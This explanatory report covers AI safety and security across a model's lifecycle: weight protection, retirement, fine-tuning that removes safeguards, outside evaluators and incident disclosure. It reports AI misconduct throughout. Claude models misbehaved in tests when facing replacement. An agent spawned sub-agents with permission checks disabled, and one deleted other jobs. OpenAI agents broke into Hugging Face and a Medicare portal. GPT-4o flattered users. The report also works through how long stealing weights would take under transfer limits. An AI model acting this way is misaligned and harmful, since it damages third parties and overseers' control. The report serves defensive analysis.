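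The protocol in this example should require more than 100 portable X-rays, because with so few, a difference of five missed cases could be due to chance. If the manufacturer tries version after version on the same X-rays, it may choose one that happens to suit those images, so it should save some unused ones for the final test.

The plan covers only improvements to the program's existing task, so the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA if it later wants the program to look for tumours or read children's X-rays.

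This method suits a program with one task and a correct answer for each case. Nobody could list all the ways an update might change a general chatbot. A plan for GPT-4o would have caught the flattery only if someone had thought to include a test for it. A developer could still use a similar plan for a narrow change, such as adding a language to the bank's assistant, if it chose the test questions and the pass mark beforehand.

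Adding a loop from operation back to evaluation is therefore enough to fix the lifecycle model for updates. A change plan shortens the loop when the developer can foresee the change. Improvements by users need a different trigger for retesting, because the developer doesn't decide when they happen. The developer can retest the model on a fixed schedule, as Anthropic's first policy required, using the best tools and prompts available by then. It can also retest when an important new tool appears, which may happen well before the next scheduled test.

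### Retirement

A developer that retires a model has to decide when to stop offering it, how long to help customers who depend on it, and whether to delete the weights. These steps may be years apart.

ETSI's rule on deleting data at decommissioning does not mention weights, so it is unclear whether a developer that withdraws a model must delete the weights. The standard's rule on transfers does mention models, and requires an organisation that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data to involve the data custodians and securely dispose of those assets, so that security problems do not pass from one system to another.

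Developers have good reasons to keep a retired model's weights. If a customer reports harm, investigators may need to run the model again, as AISI's researchers did with Mythos 5. Scientists may want to compare it with later models. But METR's argument about theft also applies to a retired model, because the weights are a risk even if nobody uses them. The model may also have memorised personal information from its training data. A developer that keeps the weights must therefore keep paying to protect them.

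In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models that later go into significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it and record any preferences it expresses about future models, though the company did not commit to acting on those preferences. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to particular models and the models' possible welfare. Another reason was safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

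This commitment preserves a model but doesn't keep it available to customers. It also leaves open what would happen to the weights if Anthropic closed or another company bought it. ETSI's rule on transfers would matter most in those cases, because the people who had protected the weights might be leaving.

Users can depend on a model more than its developer expects. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained, some that they had lost a useful tool and others that they missed the model's warmth. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. A few months before the August removal, OpenAI had withdrawn an update because it made GPT-4o flatter users, and pleasing users too much may also make a model harder to retire.

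Businesses need time to prepare for a model's retirement. Under its policy for developers, Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In that time, the bank would have to choose a replacement, evaluate it, test the whole assistant again and tell its customers. The manufacturer of a medical device might need much longer, particularly if the new model required fresh authorisation. Businesses should therefore negotiate a notice period based on how long their own tests take.

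A developer's own products may also depend on an old model. When Fable 5's filters blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. If Anthropic had switched off Opus 4.8 without a substitute, part of Fable 5's safeguards would have stopped working. Before retiring a model, a developer has to find out which products, filters and emergency fallbacks still use it.

Lifecycle models should divide the end-of-life phase into the end of service, the end of support and the deletion of the weights, with a date and a responsible person for each. A loop back to an earlier phase doesn't separate these events. The developer of an open-weight model can only end its support, because other people have copies of the weights.

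## Which safety and security work belongs to no single phase?

Even when every phase has a responsible person, there may be no one responsible for safety or security work that runs through several phases. These cross-cutting activities include staff training, documentation, incident planning, protection against disloyal insiders, and governance, which means deciding who is responsible for what and checking that they do it.

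This work can go undone because each manager assumes somebody else is doing it. Suppose the bank's engineering manager writes an incident plan for the customer assistant, with a list of people to call. After the launch, the operations manager takes over the assistant and expects engineering to keep the list current. Both managers do everything their own phase requires, but when a customer reports seeing a stranger's balance two years later, half the people on the list have left the bank.

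### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic had a much larger gap of this kind until April 2026. In May 2025 it began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but the classifiers did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to models without these classifiers and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often too loosely to stop even an attacker with basic technical skills.

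A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning. Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 of them. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company's February risk report did not cover these platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the biological and chemical risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

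The immediate cause was one wrong setting, but the division into phases may help explain why the error lasted so long. Collecting human feedback is part of training, while the classifiers were a safeguard for released models. Anyone who checked the classifiers where customers used the models would have found them working.

Safety tasks can also be missed when everyone is responsible for them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), recalls Elon Musk saying that the AI company xAI has no safety department because safety is everyone's job. Every employee can contribute to safety, but someone still has to notice when a task is left undone.

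### Where the ETSI standard puts this work

ETSI makes staff training the first principle of its design phase and requires organisations to keep the training up to date and adapt it to each person's role. But at the bank, the people who most need to recognise an attack on the assistant are those who read its logs during maintenance, and some may join years after the design phase. *Baseline Security Controls*, part of a guide from the American research organisation RAND, also puts staff training under design, although it notes that people affect security throughout the lifecycle.

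ETSI spreads its provisions on incidents over four phases:

| Phase | What the standard asks for |
|---|---|
| Design | An audit trail that helps investigators |
| Development | An incident plan and a recovery plan |
| Deployment | Help for users during and after an incident |
| Maintenance | Logs for investigating incidents |
| End of life | Nothing specific to incidents |

ETSI puts the provision on incident plans in its development chapter, but the duty to "create, test and maintain" a plan clearly continues after development. If the bank gives each team only the chapter for its own phase, the operations team, which would probably handle an incident, will not see the provision. ETSI names the kind of organisation that each principle mainly applies to, such as a developer or system operator, but each organisation has to decide which person is responsible.

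An incident plan also has to work before release. In August 2026, US Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote to Anthropic to ask about security incidents during its tests, citing a news report that its models had hacked three companies. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents, which a plan that took effect only at launch would not have covered. In a follow-up letter, the office asked whether the company could confirm that there were no other incidents.

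Outdated documentation causes trouble. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary, describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this, because neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents were monitored. ETSI recommends that developers' documentation include a suggested review frequency, which could prevent such problems if someone is assigned to do the reviews.

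The standard has no principle on governance, and none of its 72 provisions mentions insiders. Its access control rules limit what a disloyal employee can reach, and it recommends encouraging staff to report security risks. But it neither requires nor recommends that an organisation consider what a trusted administrator could do in each phase.

### Protecting the weights from training to retirement

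Weight security is the clearest example of work that belongs to no single phase, because the weights exist from the start of training until someone deletes the last copy. Someone who stole them could remove the safeguards and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, distribute the unrestricted model widely.

The people who can reach the weights, and the version they can reach, change from phase to phase:

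| Phase | Who can reach the weights | What protects them | What a gap would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training engineers and computer administrators | Secure computers; a second person's approval for access | Snapshots and the base model, before most safety training |
| Evaluation | Staff who prepare versions for testing | Tools that let testers run a model but not copy it | A version without safeguards |
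| Deployment, including internal use | Administrators wherever the model runs | Separate networks, limits on outgoing data, monitoring | The finished model, without its outer filters |
| Retirement | Archive managers and people who dispose of hardware | Continued access controls; destruction of old disks | A forgotten copy whose theft nobody notices |

Anthropic described several of these measures in its October 2024 security plans. Staff would get only temporary access to model weights, with a colleague's approval, and researchers' tools would work without direct access to the weights. It also planned to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them. By August 2026 its risk report listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, a ban on unapproved software and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six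 of the ten, according to ai.rud.is, so outsiders can't tell how completely those controls work.

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are very large files. If a model has *N* weights of *b* bytes each and the limit is *r* bytes per second, copying it takes

*t* = *Nb*/*r*

A model with 375 billion weights of two bytes each, about the size of the largest K2-Horizon model, fills 750 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost nine days to copy it, which gives the security staff time to notice. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut the time to about two days. But if the developer also keeps a copy at a data centre that allows transfers at one gigabyte per second, the thief could take the uncompressed weights from there in less than 13 minutes.

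The same applies to a gap between phases. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% in each of five phases. If the phases are independent, the total chance is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. If the developer neglects retirement and the chance there rises to 20%, the total becomes 23%. Halving the risk in all the other phases would reduce the total only to about 22%, so fixing the neglected phase would help much more.

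METR recommends having this protection ready before training, but not every developer plans to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises stronger weight security "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are good at certain dangerous tasks. Most such evidence comes from testing a trained model, so if the new controls take three months to install, the weights have only the old protection for those three months.

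Some protections take longer to build than a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights in only a few physical locations during training and deployment, but warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that secure hardware supply chains and facilities could also take many years. A manager responsible for one phase of one model has little reason to start such a project.

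### How secure are the weights now?

Anthropic's current protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown attacks. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher standard. It also expects protecting its models to become harder as it uses more computing providers with uneven security. Better controls on customers may make stealing a model more attractive, because they close easier ways to misuse it.

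Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. That month, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and first released models with the new biological safeguards. The change made the policy easier to meet, but it left out the people who may be able to reach the weights most easily.

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry strengthen security once AI can automate the work of top research teams. Security should then be roughly at level 4 of the five on RAND's scale for protecting weights, high enough to make theft unlikely even by well-resourced attackers. Controls on insiders should cover everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations alone, but it plans to fund ambitious security research and to collect logs of all critical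 development work in one place, where AI can search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems.

Central logging is useful across phases because an insider's action during training may look suspicious only when compared with another during deployment. The logs have to be complete, but in August Anthropic's automated monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computers. Other companies are harder to assess, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some have made no public commitments on security.

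### Crossing the phases with functions

A developer can combine the lifecycle with the functional approach in a grid, with phases as columns and functions as rows. NIST's four functions, as Ee and colleagues describe them, are:

- Govern: build a culture of risk management, which includes assigning responsibilities and reviewing whether the other measures are adequate.
- Map: understand the system's context and identify the risks that come with it.
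- Measure: assess, analyse or track those risks.
- Manage: decide which risks matter most and act on them.

A small grid for the theft of weights might look like this:

| | Training | Evaluation | Deployment | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Put one person in charge of the weights in all phases | Decide who may approve copies for testing | Decide which sites may hold a copy | Decide whether to keep the weights |
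| Map | List the snapshots and who can reach them | List the versions without safeguards | List every site and contractor with access | List archived copies and old disks |
| Measure | Have a tester try to copy a snapshot | Count the copies left after testing | Check that a large transfer sets off an alarm | Check that the archive's alarms still work |
| Manage | Remove access that nobody needs | Delete leftover copies | Move the weights out of weak sites | Destroy disks and surplus copies |

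The manager of a phase can see what is due by reading down that phase's column in the grid. The person in charge of the weights checks across the rows for empty cells, especially where one manager hands over to another. That person also needs the authority to delay a handover so that gaps are fixed and not just recorded.

A grid could have helped with Anthropic's missing classifiers. A grid for biological misuse would have included the question of who could talk to a model during training, in the "map" cell for that phase. But somebody would still have had to think of the contractors, whom the February risk report had overlooked. A grid can remind people to ask a question, but a cell looks complete even when the answer in it is wrong.

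### RAND's table of controls

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), contains a larger grid. It has rows for 15 families of security controls, including access control, supply chain security, logging and incident response, and columns for four phases, which are design, develop, deploy and operate. A tick shows that a family applies in a phase.

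Eleven of the 15 families have a tick in every phase. RAND says the repetition is intentional, because each phase needs the same protection in a different form and a gap in any phase can undermine the whole system. For example, the table lists incident response in all four phases, so a team that reads only its own column will still find it, which avoids the main weakness of ETSI's arrangement.

However, 54 of the table's 60 cells are ticked, so it does little to help a manager choose what to do first. The detailed lists that accompany it are more useful because they rank the controls in each phase by how much risk they could remove. RAND calculated the ranking from published lists of threats and advises organisations to adjust it to their own circumstances.

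The table also has no row for governance or staff training. It shows which technical protections to install, whereas the NIST grid covers who is responsible and whether the protections work. A developer could use RAND's controls to fill in the "manage" row of its own grid, but would have to add a column for retirement. RAND covers retirement in a row on decommissioning, ticked only under design and operate.

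### A lifecycle with 32 stages

Another remedy is to divide the lifecycle more finely and give cross-cutting work its own place. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, August 2026) proposes 32 stages in four layers: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and 12 for the application. A new stage starts wherever there is an important change in who could attack, what they could reach or how they would get access.

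Batzolis and colleagues separate fine-tuning on sample answers from alignment based on people's preferences, though many frameworks treat all fine-tuning as one stage. An attacker could poison the first by planting bad instructions and answers, and the second by falsifying the judgements of which answer is better. The two attacks involve different people and need different checks. Batzolis and colleagues also make retirement its own stage, partly because an attacker may take over a withdrawn model's online name.

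Two "pillars" run alongside the stages. The first covers LLMOps, the tools and routines that keep a language model running. Its 12 parts include automated releases, version records, guardrails and monitoring. An attacker who took over the release system could insert a poisoned model, falsify its test record, and switch off the guardrails and alarms. A team that examined each stage separately might miss this, because a single intrusion would disable safeguards in several stages.

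The second pillar is governance, in nine categories. To build it, Batzolis and colleagues assigned provisions of NIST's framework, the EU's AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 to the layers where they apply. They then classed each provision as one that shapes decisions, such as which data to use, or one that produces evidence, such as a log or report. Leaving out the categories that run through the whole lifecycle, they counted 33 provisions:

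| Where the provisions apply | Shape decisions | Produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model layers | 10 | 1 |
| From the boundary between model and distribution onwards | 0 | 22 |

Batzolis and colleagues conclude that evidence for regulators is concentrated near deployment, while developers make the most important decisions earlier, at the stages regulators see least. A company could therefore produce every document required at release without anyone outside the company having checked how it chose its training data.

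The paper describes its model as "analytically derived rather than empirically measured". The researchers sorted the provisions of existing frameworks by judgement, and they accept that others might place some differently. For example, they count the AI Act's rule on human oversight as producing evidence, but a company that builds in a way for people to stop a system is also making a design decision. They go too far in calling enforcement "absent" from the early layers, because Article 10 of the Act sets binding rules for the training data of high-risk systems, although these do not apply yet. The general pattern is still plausible, though the ETSI standard is a partial exception because it requires records of public training data during development.

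The model's most practical idea is its three handoffs, the points where responsibility passes from one layer to the next. At the first, the data team gives the model team records of the data's origins and possible biases, but nobody outside checks that the records are complete. At the second, the developer formally releases the model with its documentation. At the third, a deployer becomes responsible for a system whose early design decisions it usually cannot see. A company could require the receiving team to sign off on each handoff, so that missing records stop the work before responsibility passes to that team.

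Even a lifecycle with 32 stages has no single stage for some work. Users' reactions to a model often become training data for the next version, but Batzolis and colleagues divide this loop among feedback collection, data sourcing and a part of the LLMOps pillar. The thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o flatter its users followed this route, and this could have happened even if each of the three teams did its own part correctly.

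Reviewing the model in full also takes a lot of time. Its stages, LLMOps parts and governance categories add up to 53 units, so a company that spent two hours reviewing each one every quarter would need 424 hours a year before fixing anything. Batzolis and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the four layers and three handoffs, then adding the 13 stages that other frameworks tend to merge or omit, and adopting the full model only as the company gains experience. They warn that a company that skips a stage keeps the risk that stage was meant to address. But a company that reviews all 53 units superficially may keep more risk than one that examines ten of them well, and nobody has yet tested which approach prevents more incidents.

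A frontier developer that trains, distributes and runs its own models could justify having most of the stages, because each involves different teams and attackers. The bank would benefit more from a one-page grid and a named person responsible for each handoff, since the AI company does nearly all the work in the data and model layers.

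## What must people outside the developing organisation do?

Anyone who supplies, changes, hosts or uses an AI model has to check the part they control and warn the others when something goes wrong. A lifecycle model centred on the developer leaves out most of this work. A software firm can remove a developer's safeguard by fine-tuning the model, and a customer can connect the model to a payment system the developer doesn't know about. People harmed by the system may never have used it, and they sometimes notice the problem before its developer does.

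### ETSI's five roles

ETSI sorts the people and organisations around an AI system into five roles. One organisation can hold several.

| Role | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anyone who creates or adapts a model or system | Test it before release, document data and design, provide security updates, report threats it cannot remove |
| System operator | An organisation that deploys or maintains a system for itself, or for others under contract | Investigate suppliers, test before deployment, log use, inform end-users |
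| Data custodian | Anyone who controls permissions for the data or sets the policy for its use | Check that the system's purpose suits the sensitivity of its training data, keep an inventory, help to clean the data |
| End-user | Employees and consumers who use the system | Protect sensitive data against unauthorised access |
| Affected entity | People and technologies that need not interact with the system | None |

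Affected entities have no duties, which makes sense because nobody can manage the risks of a system they don't use. But the standard also does little for them. Its only provision that mentions them recommends that developers and operators support them during and after a security incident.

The ETSI standard gives cloud companies no role of their own. If a cloud company only rents out computers, the standard recommends that its customers write contracts that support compliance. ETSI also says that some of the provisions for developers are "less applicable" to systems with open-source models, but doesn't list which ones. This omission matters because open models tend to involve the most people and organisations.

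### One open-weight model and four companies

Suppose a model company publishes the weights of a general-purpose model trained to refuse dangerous requests. A health-software firm downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model on 20,000 answers written by pharmacists, so that it gives direct, specific advice about medicines. A hosting company runs the new version and sells access to it. A pharmacy chain buys access and uses the model for an assistant on its website.

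A customer asks the assistant which sleeping tablets dissolve in a drink without any taste. The fine-tuned model answers, though the original would have refused. None of the pharmacists' 20,000 answers was harmful, but they taught the model to answer questions about medicines directly, which made it less likely to refuse.

ETSI would class the model company and the health-software firm as developers, and the pharmacy chain as a system operator. The hosting company is probably an operator too, because it deploys the model for others under contract. The customer is an end-user. The person given the drink suffers most but, on a literal reading, has no role, because ETSI defines affected entities as those "not directly affected" by AI systems. The wording may be a mistake, but it leaves unclear how the standard treats people who are directly harmed.

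### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) shows this effect in real models. After fine-tuning on a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, a Llama 2 chat model answered 16.1% of harmful requests harmfully, up from 0.3%. The researchers also deliberately removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, which cost less than $0.20.

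Newer models have similar problems. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

A firm can detect the simpler version of this fault cheaply. If a fine-tuned model answers 16.1% of harmful requests, the chance that a test with 20 such requests reveals at least one failure is

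1 − (1 − 0.161)^20 ≈ 0.97

This assumes that the failures are independent and that the test requests resemble the real ones. The health-software firm could write 20 requests in an afternoon, and would learn more by also giving them to the original model. The test would miss a fault that appears only under an unusual instruction, like the misalignment that Clarke and colleagues produced with mixed data. But it would have been enough for the firm, which had checked whether the advice was medically correct and had not thought to check whether the model still refused.

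### Who can find the fault and who can fix it

All four companies could have found the fault, and each could do something about it.

| Company | How it could find the fault | What it could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Test popular versions that others publish | Publish a warning and a more robust model | It cannot recall copies |
| Health-software firm | Compare refusals before and after fine-tuning | Retrain the model and warn its customers | It does not see the conversations |
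| Hosting company | Scan requests and answers, if its contracts allow | Filter or suspend the model for all its customers | It may not know what each customer uses the model for |
| Pharmacy chain | Read logs and complaints | Switch the assistant off or add a filter | It cannot easily repair the model |

The pharmacy chain can act fastest, but it can protect only its own customers. If 30 other businesses use the same model through the hosting company, a filter there protects all of them. Only retraining removes the fault itself, and the health-software firm is best placed to do it because it has the data and knows what it changed.

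The hosting company is well placed to monitor how the model is used but has little reason to do so. It earns money from each request, its customers may not want it to read their patients' questions, and it can say with some justification that it only runs what others have built. The pharmacy chain has the strongest reason to monitor the model but often has the least information, a problem that deployers also raised in NIST's workshops on monitoring.

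### What EU law asks of those who change a model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for companies that change a high-risk system and companies that modify a general-purpose model. Article 25 covers high-risk systems. A distributor, importer, deployer or other company takes on the duties of a provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
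- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The pharmacy assistant is probably not high-risk while it only answers questions about medicines. But the Act classifies emergency triage of patients as high-risk. If the pharmacy chain began using the assistant to decide which callers need an ambulance, the chain would become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that include risk management, technical documentation and monitoring.

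The previous provider would then no longer count as the provider of that system. It would still have to cooperate and supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs, unless it had clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a firm that cannot foresee what its customers will do, but one sentence in the terms of sale can leave the pharmacy chain with all of the duties and little of the knowledge needed to carry them out. Like the other rules for high-risk systems on the Act's list, Article 25 will matter in practice only from December 2027.

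Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model poses systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

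Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to this threshold. In O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments, for example, the fine-tuning attacks used about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion for the original training. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens for a model of a given size, so the threshold would be about 183 billion tokens, about 600 times as many as the attacks used.

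The threshold therefore measures how much computation a company has used to modify the model, not how much the model's behaviour has changed. There are good reasons for such a rule, because regulators can check computation more easily than behaviour, and thousands of small firms avoid paperwork designed for the makers of large models. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. But in the pharmacy example, the health-software firm falls below the threshold and its product is not high-risk, so neither rule requires it to check that the model still refuses. Consumer and liability law might help the victim afterwards.

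### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Outsiders can also examine the developer itself. Until recently, they usually received only the finished model to test, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught one of the most serious incidents of 2026, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which nobody can discover by testing the model alone.

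In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), there are six evaluators, and the company cannot veto their reports. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

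METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, with access that let it assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on models, computing and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

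METR also publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research in the company's August 2026 *Risk Report*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would have found that argument hard to make without access to internal data.

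Readers cannot check most of it, however. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions, describe the important ones and explain whether its conclusions depended on them. This is much better than silent editing, but the public must still trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

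*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. In Gyges's view, METR also has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

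The objection about ties has been weaker since November, when METR published a conclusion that must have been unwelcome to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also took no payment for the assessment, although it used free access to Anthropic's models. The objection about staff still has force, since Bot Mutiny puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which means the assessment took about half a year of one person's work. Gyges is also right about authority, because METR can tell the public that it disagrees with a decision but cannot delay a launch.

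### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.
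- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within it. A separate test of OpenAI's monitoring is planned.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests measure behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings.

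NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but praises the choice of organisations and points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

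OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but cannot ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its own work essential.

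The rule about employees could still be a serious restriction. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring was switched off for a week in October. If the logs for that week are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that it was unable to publish something, and readers would not know whether it was trivial.

### Government institutes and the promised auditors

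Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for money, which gives them an independence that private evaluators find hard to match. The UK's AI Security Institute can also publish bad news about itself, as it did after its hacking test in July 2026. But government institutes do depend on companies for access, and the UK institute had only a short first look at Fable 5 before its release.

Auditors are the newest outside participants. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire theirs by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors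 may be in place before they have standards to audit against.

| Outside check | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Non-profit; took no payment for its first assessment; some social ties | No veto; the company may redact, and METR may say so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and staff | Outside organisation; scope agreed with OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions and limits on what employees say |
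| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Sets its own priorities within that run | Publishes, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Non-profit; scope agreed with OpenAI | Findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Publishes some of what it learns |
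| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever companies grant | Part of a government | Publishes its own reports |
| Auditors under the accord | Not yet settled | Each company hires its own | Not yet settled |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest of these on access, but none of the evaluators can stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Influence is the hardest of the three to secure through a voluntary agreement, but a company could provide it by promising in advance not to release a model until it has answered an evaluator's objections in writing.

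All of these evaluators also look at the developer, so none of them would have examined the health-software firm in the pharmacy example. There are far more firms like that than frontier developers.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

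The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried to obtain unpublished data from another Australian health agency and failed. It then found a way to make the Medicare statistics portal's server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

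The warning took about three months to reach the people at the top of the Australian government. The dates are in Australian time.

| Period | Who knew | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Apparently nobody | up to 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI | 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | OpenAI and, from the second day, staff at Services Australia | 9 |

OpenAI discovered the breach after the Hugging Face incident in July prompted it to search billions of past training and test runs. It delayed disclosing the breach because it wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

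When it did write, it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox. The agency's staff then spent several days confirming that the weakness was real. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email arrived.

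PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, a government inquiry, called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures were good for malicious attacks but not designed to recognise a new kind of incident, so nobody considered the incident's wider importance early on.

The delay mattered even though the agent seems to have done little damage. Only Services Australia could fix the vulnerability in its portal, and until it was told, anyone else who found the vulnerability could have exploited it. The agency was neither a customer of OpenAI nor a user of the agent. ETSI's standard would at best treat it as an affected entity. The standard only recommends supporting such entities, and it places that recommendation in the deployment phase, which an internal test never reaches.

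Australia plans to create a regulator and legally binding standards for frontier AI companies. The standards would require security controls at every stage of development and rapid notice of incidents, with financial penalties that the government has yet to specify, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A reporting deadline would have helped in OpenAI's case, where the company took 29 days to report. The EU's usual 15-day limit for serious incidents would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks earlier.

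But a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident doesn't cover the 54 days before that, and it gives the company a small reason not to look. The new standards will therefore have to require companies to monitor their internal tests as well as promptly report whatever they find.

### How warnings travel

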